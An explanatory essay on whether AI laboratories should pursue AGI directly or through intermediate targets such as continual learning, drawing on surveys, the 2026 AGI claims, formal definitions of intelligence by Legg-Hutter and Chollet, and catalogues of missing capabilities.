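# How to prioritise AGI research: direct pursuit versus intermediate capability targets

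## The choice between aiming at AGI and aiming at its missing parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and competence of human intelligence, although researchers disagree about the exact definition. Money, computing power and skilled staff are limited, so people who want to build AGI or influence how it arrives have to decide what to work on first. They can aim at general intelligence itself, or they can try to fix something that present systems do badly, such as retaining what they learned last week.

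Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget for the coming year and already sells a language model, a program that reads and writes text and can carry out tasks on a computer. One group of its researchers wants to spend the budget on a larger version of the model. Another wants to spend it on enabling the model to learn after release, because the present model doesn't retain what users tell it from one month to the next. An accountancy firm using it, for example, has to explain its way of coding expenses every month. A larger model would probably need a shorter explanation and be better at many other things, but the firm would still have to repeat the explanation each month.

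The group that wants the larger model practises direct pursuit. It chooses research by whether the work brings general intelligence closer, without first picking a missing capability to solve. Learning after release is an intermediate target, which is a narrower capability with its own measure of success. Researchers pursue intermediate targets because they think general intelligence needs them or will be reached through them.

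Which group is right depends largely on what the larger model can do. If it can take in months of correspondence at once, the April session will include everything the staff wrote in March. The accountants' problem is then solved as a by-product, and a year of dedicated research would look wasted. If the larger model has the same gap, the laboratory starts work on it a year late, though with a better model. The dedicated research can also fail, and it may prove unnecessary if a system can reach human breadth without this sort of learning.

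### How a model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the next word, and computes a penalty, the loss, which is large when the network gave the real next word a low probability. It then changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the penalty:

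new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt (for instance, by running code against tests), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After that, they normally freeze the weights and release the model.

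A released model can still adapt within a session. If the accountants paste in three correctly coded expense claims, the model will usually code the fourth in the same way. This is called in-context learning, where the model uses the information it is given without changing its weights. Someone can save notes from one session and feed them into the next, which helps, but the model has to process them again each time. The researchers who want learning after release would like some lasting part of the system to change with use, without damaging its existing abilities.

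Scaling means improving a system by increasing model size, training data or computation. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes it as the main route to better AI over the past decade. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment of training text, so doubling both the model and the text quadruples the computation. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said that more than 100,000 of the company's processors had gone into training it and that 400,000 more were coming. Training at this scale is so expensive that a larger model and a research programme on something else compete for the same machines.

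Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares them to student exams. Advocates of the larger model have many benchmarks to choose from. Learning after release needs a different kind of test, in which the examiner teaches the system something, gives it other work, and checks days later whether it still has both the new skill and its old ones.

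### Three things that people call direct

People use "direct" for at least three different commitments, and an argument against one of them often leaves the others standing.

Aiming directly at AGI can mean three things. The first is betting that scaling up current methods will produce AGI. The second is choosing research by its contribution to general intelligence, so that a laboratory pursues whichever method looks best, whether that is a larger model, more reinforcement learning or a new design. The third is running an organisation whose only product is AGI and which sells nothing until AGI exists.

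OpenAI's account of Astra shows how the bet and the rule can diverge. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that the company credits the model to years of work on pre-training (learning to predict the next word), reinforcement learning and alignment, which is the effort to make a model do what its developers intend. That work involved a great deal of scaling, but it also required inventing new methods.

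Researchers can also aim at AGI without relying on scale. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the researchers who took up AGI as their goal in the 1990s, decades before anyone could train a model on the internet. Ben Goertzel recalls that people who talked of building thinking machines then were taken for cranks. Joscha Bach, another of those pioneers, still has no faith in size. He says that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. If someone with Bach's view decided to work on learning from little data by itself, with a separate measure of success, that would be an intermediate target, so one researcher's plans can include both approaches.

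How an organisation earns its money is a poor guide to whether it pursues AGI directly or through intermediate targets. Direct pursuit, the alternative to intermediate targets, properly means choosing research by what brings AGI closer. OpenAI can do this while selling Astra by subscription and charging developers $10 per million input tokens, as The Tribune reports, and offering a separate cybersecurity model through Amazon, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). A company with nothing to sell could spend its first five years on an intermediate target, such as enabling models to learn after release.

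The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* presents a strong version of the opposing view. It lists six basic research problems, including continual learning and data efficiency, and argues that AGI is as far away as the time it takes to solve each one. It also claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. The case for intermediate targets needs only the weaker claim that some necessary capability will come too slowly, or not at all, unless people work on it specifically.

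### What AI researchers said in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AAAI also surveyed 475 people from its wider community. Of these respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. The sample therefore leans heavily towards universities, while companies build most of the largest models.

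Two figures from the survey are often quoted. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum note on the report, reports that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile, against 23% for the direct pursuit of AGI. Neither figure quite amounts to a vote against direct pursuit.

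The 76% figure reflects respondents' views on scaling. A researcher who thinks that AGI needs some other method can answer "very unlikely" and still choose all her work by whether it brings AGI closer. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, seems to doubt scaling for that sort of reason. She tells Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that neural networks need to work together with explicit, rule-based reasoning. For example, a language model might draft an answer and a second component, built on logical rules, might check whether it makes sense. Press accounts also differ over what respondents were judging. The Decoder writes of scaling existing AI systems in general, whereas Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the same 76% as a verdict on scaling large language models, which is a narrower claim and easier to accept.

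The 77% chose a condition about risk and benefit over AGI. An intermediate target such as learning after release could fail that condition as easily as a larger model could, so their choice does not favour intermediate targets. Some of the 77% may have wanted more cautious work on AGI, and others may have wanted useful specialised systems. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed a pause in research until safety mechanisms are in place, so few of the 77% can have wanted all work to stop.

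The percentages are hard to interpret because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical world), and AAAI warns of self-selection bias in the embodied AI results. In the reasoning chapter, 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, that is, built on explicit rules. If that is a share of those who took the questions, it comes to about 160 people, or a third of the sample, yet The Decoder presents it as the view of over 60% of researchers. The AGI figures may have the same weakness, since people who volunteer to answer questions about AGI probably hold firmer opinions on it than their colleagues, in one direction or the other.

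*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, also found doubt about present methods, with 27% of participants agreeing that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. Agreement varied by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers averaged 2.40 or less. A survey with more safety researchers would have produced a different result, and the AAAI's university-heavy sample probably leans sceptical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the opposite bias, that such surveys may attract optimists about the field, and adds that the framing of a question can change the answers substantially.

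The larger problem is age, since everyone answered the AAAI's questions before the models of 2026 existed. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the report's chapters, told Gizmodo in *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that the perception of AI is a year or two behind the technology. Rodney Brooks, who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that public discussion accepts too much of the hype. Some expert expectations from 2025 already look doubtful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a survey from that year, one quarter of experts gave only a 30% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them. Mathematicians still have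 to check it, but the 76% should count only as a record of opinion in early 2025.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Within days, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared the post and said that the AGI era was beginning, though he dated it only loosely, to "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He also said that he personally thought "we're there".

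*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that Astra scored strongly on several, but that nobody had directly evaluated it on other proposed dimensions. No test for AGI is generally accepted. Astra did very well on ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar environments, but even ARC Prize cautions that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The society also notes that a more capable internal model produced the proposed mathematical proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it, and that what several systems can do together is not evidence that any one of them is general.

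The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Business Today reports that Marcus and Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten tasks, with success on eight as strong evidence of generality, and that Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two. That list, like the others, is not an accepted standard. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang had announced AGI before, had recently called the term effectively meaningless, and sells the processors that his post advertised. He could still be right, but his post gives very little information about Astra.

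Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of AGI much earlier, to the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language makes an open-ended range of tasks possible. On this view, generality and skill are separate, and those early models were general but not very skilled.

Later statements are about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best people in virtually every field. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", after a researcher at Anthropic claimed to have used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, another great open problem. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe,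 and that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard. These are forecasts by people who build the systems, and they don't include a test either.

Suppose Huang and Brockman are right on some reasonable definition. If Astra's weights stay fixed after release, as is usual, the accountants will still have to explain their expense codes every month. Even if the model counts as AGI, the laboratory will still have to decide whether to work on that problem or train something larger. If Huang and Brockman are wrong, some capability is missing, and the laboratory has to judge whether to work on it directly or expect it from the next model.

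Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports Wang's argument that if AI can help with a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the main constraints left are specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experiments, and that AI could soon conduct AI research on its own. A laboratory that believed this would have less reason to assign its own people to work on learning after release, since its models might soon do that work faster. It would also have chosen a narrower capability, skill at AI research, to pursue first.

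## Whether general intelligence can serve as a research target

Researchers who pursue general intelligence directly need a way to tell which work brings it closer. Huang and Brockman announced AGI without defining it, and the harm was mostly confusion. A laboratory that plans a year's work around an undefined AGI has a more practical problem, because it can't tell whether building a larger model or enabling models to learn after release would be the bigger step towards it.

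*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a goal that can guide a field. The goal must be feasible, meaning that nothing in theory rules it out; consistent, so that a goal called "general" really is general; and assessable, meaning that it leads to subgoals and comes with a metric for progress. The paper, whose authors include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, applies these conditions to well-known definitions of AGI and rejects every one it lists. The sorting is a bit loose, since OpenAI's definition appears twice, once under another paper's name, and fails for inconsistency in one place and for being impossible to assess in the other. Consistency also seems the least important condition for a laboratory choosing between projects, which can still use a badly named goal to rank them.

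### What each kind of definition would have a laboratory do

Some definitions of AGI are based on the breadth of tasks a system can perform, and others on its ability to learn tasks, a set of capabilities or a single underlying mechanism. A laboratory would pursue different research under each definition.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI broadly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A laboratory using that definition would test its model on a sample of paid jobs and fund whatever raised the total score most cheaply, which could well be a larger model. It wouldn't much care whether the model had learned accountancy from three examples or three million. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that such definitions don't specify whether the human in the comparison is the best person at each task, someone picked at random or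 an average. The choice of tasks matters as much. Google DeepMind's definition covers most cognitive tasks, whereas Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could make coffee in a random kitchen, which would require a laboratory to work on robotics.

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition Fletcher and Khan also discuss. Under this definition, the number of examples a model needs matters a great deal, and a model that already knows every accounting standard gets little credit for that knowledge. The laboratory would probably fund research on learning from little data or learning after release.

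Dan Hendrycks and colleagues break AGI into ten capabilities and ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult. A laboratory using their definition would work on the capability with the lowest score, so it would pursue AGI through a series of intermediate targets.

Others hope that general intelligence comes from a single mechanism. Chollet (2019) writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that if the human brain ran a universal algorithm of intelligence, the field would have one problem to solve, and reverse-engineering the brain might be the shortest way to solve it. One reason to suspect a single mechanism is that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a number called g. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that factor analysis, the statistical method behind g,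 shows only that a common cause is possible, because many other causal structures would produce the same correlations. Chollet thinks that human intelligence is far from universal and compares it with physical fitness. Scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, but that would not show that a fit person can handle any physical task, such as one on the surface of Venus.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

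Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to make breadth exact. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing buttons, because the formula uses only the action the agent chooses after any given history. An environment, μ, takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a game does. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including the probabilities of any chance events, and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.

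K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10 (real ones would take far more). An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment adds 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.11, to its score, while a perfect result in the complex one adds less than 0.001.

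Some environments have to weigh more than others, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that make the simpler prediction tend to score higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue.

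*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the definition. This matters because other weights could reverse the ranking of two agents, and a laboratory following the measure would then draw different guidance from it.

Nobody can compute the score, because confirming K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program. The obvious way to do that is to run them all and check the output, but some never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their measure. They suggest replacing K with a computable measure that counts running time as well as program length, then testing agents on a large sample of environments. The C-Test, an earlier related measure, did something similar with letter-sequence puzzles and gave reasonable results on people. The sampled version might meet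 the demand for a metric, but it still wouldn't help researchers identify subgoals. The score also doesn't depend on how an agent works, and Legg and Hutter write that they wouldn't care if an agent with a very high score were a gigantic table of ready-made answers.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

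He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gets out of what it already knew and what it has experienced, over a stated range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The difficulty of generalising measures how far the behaviour the task finally requires differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training, after allowing for what the developers built in. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability and counts only those that lead to the required skill, so a system that learns unreliably scores lower. Suppose two systems learn a firm's expense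 codes equally well, and the difficulty is 0.6 for both. If priors and experience add up to 0.9 for the first system and 0.3 for the second, the second scores three times as high.

Chollet also defines these terms using Kolmogorov complexity, so their exact values can't be computed either. His practical substitute is ARC, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to prepare for. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show.

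*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more serious concern for choosing research. It warns that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's definition may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

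Chollet's formula for measuring intelligence requires someone to specify the range of tasks and the value of each. He therefore calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim at AGI in an absolute sense, and recommends aiming at the human range of tasks with a definite threshold of competence. General intelligence can serve as a research target on those terms, but much of the argument is then about which tasks to include, since no formula can determine that.

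### The proposal to replace AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the word "general" and replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills.

The proposal starts from the claim that people are specialists. Evolution made walking easy for humans and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player who has ever lived, but he is good only by human standards, because writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. The proposal claims that AI systems also do best when they specialise. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made dramatic gains through training and design choices specific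 to that problem. The proposal predicts that a system that also had to fold laundry would do worse at proteins unless it developed specialised parts.

The mathematical support is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Similarly, in prediction, a learner might have to guess the digit that follows 01010101. If every continuation is equally likely, guessing that the pattern will continue and guessing that it will break are each right half the time. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a goal covering anything computable is not feasible.

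The theorem is a much weaker objection than this suggests, because possible problems don't all occur equally often. Patterns that have held for a long time usually continue, and invoices from one supplier tend to look alike. A learner that relies on these regularities can beat another across a huge range of real tasks. Legg and Hutter answered the objection in 2007 by pointing out that their weights are not uniform, and Chollet makes a similar point about the tasks that matter in this universe. Legg and Hutter's measure is also a scale, and researchers can try to move up it without expecting to reach the top.

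Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't need the theorem. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but arithmetic helps with both expense claims and physics, so effort on one task often helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to find out how much real tasks share, and AlphaFold is good evidence about one task, protein structure prediction.

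SAI has trouble meeting the third condition set out in the SAI paper. The paper limits SAI to tasks with utility but leaves utility undefined, saying that the choice is largely separate from its argument. Without a list of tasks, speed of adaptation can't be measured. Speed also depends on what a system already knows, and one that met the task during training will seem to learn it instantly. Chollet's formula corrects for this by dividing by priors and experience. In the laboratory's dispute, a larger model that needs a shorter explanation of the expense codes has adapted faster, and so has a model that remembers last month's explanation. SAI supports both options until someone decides whether timing restarts each month.

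The SAI paper says its definition is closest to Chollet's, except that Chollet uses the word "general" and advises measuring progress against people. It argues that the difference is more than semantic, because researchers who think of humans as general may settle for imitating them. The warning is fair, but laboratories using either definition would probably fund much the same work.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already objected to LeCun's view in a December 2025 post that Elon Musk endorsed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis claims only that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and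 data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains were roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, real people with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

Hassabis is right that something can be general without being universal. However, his own standard is of little use for planning research, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and the right program would also meet it. The reply has the same weakness as the appeal to the theorem, since nearly all the possible problems it counts are ones that nobody will ever want solved. A laboratory needs to know how wide a range of tasks people want done a system can learn at a price the laboratory can afford, and neither side's definition of "general" measures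 that.

### The case against any single goal

The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues that a better definition of AGI would not make it a good research goal. It describes six traps in setting research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft illustrate several of these traps. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 described an agreement between the companies under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The same word therefore covered two different goals, which is an example of the illusion of consensus. A goal lottery occurs when incentives or luck, rather than merit, decide what researchers aim at, and a profit threshold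 in a contract is a clear case. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold may reward a company for postponing the declaration or keeping its capabilities vague. The charter's definition also counts only paid work. Presenting that choice as a technical matter is an example of presuming value-neutrality, because whether caring for a relative should count is a moral and political question.

The trap of supercharging bad science affects how researchers describe their results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a paper that treated a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". To test that claim, researchers would have to define imagination, explain how the measured ability relates to it and say which result would count against it. Without those steps, they can explore freely and then present an interesting finding as confirmation of a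 hypothesis they never stated. Because AGI is such a vague goal, almost any improvement can count as confirmation.

Generality debt is the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions. Suppose the laboratory sells its model to the accountants as a general assistant. It never has to say which expense systems the model should handle, what error rate is acceptable or who checks the results, so it has no standard conditions for testing the model. The firm makes those decisions later, probably after something goes wrong. If nobody asked accountants what they needed, the laboratory has also fallen into the last trap, normalised exclusion, which means setting goals without involving affected people and other disciplines. In the paper's more serious example, commercial image-recognition systems labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after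 it came to light.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, a variety of goals and approaches, and wider participation in choosing them. Variety would mean, for example, spreading computing power more evenly across lines of research. They point to the decades when the field neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. If the field must have an overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting people. Few people would object to that goal, but it would help a laboratory even less than AGI does in choosing between building a larger model and developing models that learn after release.

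"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" also discusses the view that AGI is a good goal which needs better definitions. Its main example is the "levels of AGI" of Morris and colleagues, which grade systems by performance and generality and tie the levels to specific risks. The paper concedes that such work might avoid some of the traps it describes, and that it can't rule out a better definition. It replies that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with a variety of research goals, and that the term now carries so much hype that careful definitions won't contain it.

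The first part of that answer counts against making AGI everyone's goal, but not against one laboratory pursuing it while others pursue different things. A varied field would presumably include a few such laboratories. The part about hype is plausible after the announcements of September 2026. But the paper argues from examples and doesn't compare research done in the name of AGI with similar research that doesn't use the term, so it can't show how much damage the term does.

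### Objections that also apply to intermediate targets

The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to an intermediate target, because it isn't presented as general. Such a target is also closer to the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for. Several of the other objections still apply.

"Learning after release" can also create an illusion of consensus. One researcher may count a system that saves notes and reads them back, while another insists that the weights must change. The target also involves value judgments, such as whether an accounting firm's model should remember what it saw in a client's confidential files. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning from little data as it does to AGI. No learner can solve every possible problem with little data, so learning from little data is a meaningful target only for a stated range of tasks.

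Chasing scores may be a bigger danger for intermediate targets than for AGI, because intermediate targets depend so heavily on having a measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of ARC for this reason. Chess is the standard example of the danger. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected that a chess program would need planning, several kinds of learning and much else that human players use, so chess looked like a good step towards understanding thought. Deep Blue won in 1997 with almost none of these abilities, and Chollet writes that its builders had learned little except how to build a chess program. To guard against this, he would test systems on tasks that their developers couldn't know in advance. A test of learning after release would need the same protection, since a developer who knew which expense codes the examiner would teach could train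 the model on them beforehand.

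## Catalogues of unsolved capabilities

A laboratory that wants to pursue intermediate targets must first identify them. The researchers who want their model to learn after release chose that target because they had seen the model forget what users told it. But a single observed failure doesn't show what else is missing or which gap matters most. Several researchers have tried to answer those questions by cataloguing the capabilities that they say AGI needs and present systems lack. Some start from what people can do and check whether machines can match it, while others start from what machines do badly.

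### Lists made from people and lists made from failures

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human intelligence test results by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Seven are general knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The other three concern memory. Working memory holds information in mind during a task, long-term storage keeps new information for later, and long-term retrieval finds what is already stored without making things up. In one storage test, the examiner asks the system to lay out a balance sheet according to a standard they discussed earlier in the week.

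*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to identify eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions, such as planning and suppressing habitual responses, keep behaviour directed at a goal. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of the sample that each system outperforms on each faculty. It illustrates this method only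 with hypothetical systems.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book, starts from failures. It lists seven open problems:

- learning from limited data
- out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on inputs or tasks that differ systematically from the training data
- compositional reasoning, or combining known concepts in new ways
- continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones
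- self-evaluation and metacognition
- working out goals from incomplete instructions
- autonomous adaptation to a changing environment

Kriuk includes only problems he considers demonstrably unsolved, and infers from them that pursuing AGI directly is premature. The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a similar list of six problems: hierarchical planning (making plans that contain smaller plans), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

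Both ways of making a list have blind spots. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory uses statistics to identify abilities on which people differ, so it can miss an ability that everyone has to much the same degree. For example, nearly all adults can learn a new skill without losing an old one, and the storage tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe check whether a system retains new information but not whether it keeps its old skills. A list based on people can also include things that matter less in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, and one of their tests is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Burnell and colleagues would also measure speed, but leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

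A list of failures can include only those its author has noticed, so a system could solve all six problems in the forum essay and still fail at something else. Such lists also go out of date as systems improve. They leave out whatever machines already do well, so they can't serve as descriptions of general intelligence.

### Where four capabilities appear

Present systems are often said to lack sample efficiency (how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill), out-of-distribution generalisation, continual learning and calibration (agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right). The catalogues treat these four capabilities quite differently.

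| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Kriuk | *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human intelligence tests | Research on human cognition | Failures of present systems | Failures of present systems |
| Contents | 10 abilities | 8 faculties, 2 composites | 7 problems | 6 problems |
| Sample efficiency | Absent; nearest is finding a rule from a few examples | No separate item; lists kinds of learning, not the data they need | Learning from limited data | Data efficiency |
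| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Partly covered by on-the-spot reasoning | Partly covered by learning and problem solving | Out-of-distribution generalisation | Generalisation |
| Continual learning | Long-term memory storage | Divided between learning and memory | Continual learning without catastrophic forgetting | Continual learning |
| Calibration | Absent; nearest is avoiding hallucinations | Confidence calibration, under metacognition | Self-evaluation and metacognition | Absent; nearest is reliability |

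Only the lists of failures include sample efficiency as a separate item, probably because human tests compare people with roughly similar amounts of experience. Examiners therefore rarely need to consider how much reading went into an answer. A language model has read far more than any person could, so a model and a person with equal scores may differ hugely in how efficiently they learned. Chollet designed his measure of intelligence to reveal that difference.

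Hallucination and reliability are the listed items closest to calibration, but neither is really a substitute for it. To test for hallucinations, or made-up answers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest asking what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. A model could pass by refusing every doubtful question and still be badly overconfident about the ones it answers. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* uses "reliability" to mean being right so often that nobody has to check, which for some tasks might be 99.999% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60% is well calibrated but far from reliable.

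Continual learning appears in some form in all four catalogues, which seems to strongly support working on it, but an assistant that saves notes and reads them back would achieve it under some of their definitions and not others. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, and include its built-in tools, so the notes would count. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* defines continual learning as the end of any division between training and use, so the notes would not count. Hendrycks and colleagues are in between. An assistant could use notes to answer many of their test questions, but they describe database lookup as a workaround that hides the lack of real memory, and suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

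The lists aren't fully independent either. Burnell and colleagues cite the earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, and complain that existing efforts cover too little of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. Because the people who wrote the four lists read much of the same literature, their agreement on a gap is weaker evidence than if they had each found it separately.

### Choosing a target from a list

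Before a laboratory spends a year on an item from one of these lists, it should ask whether AGI needs the capability, whether researchers can work on it separately from the others, and whether they can measure progress. Continual learning and calibration are strong on different criteria.

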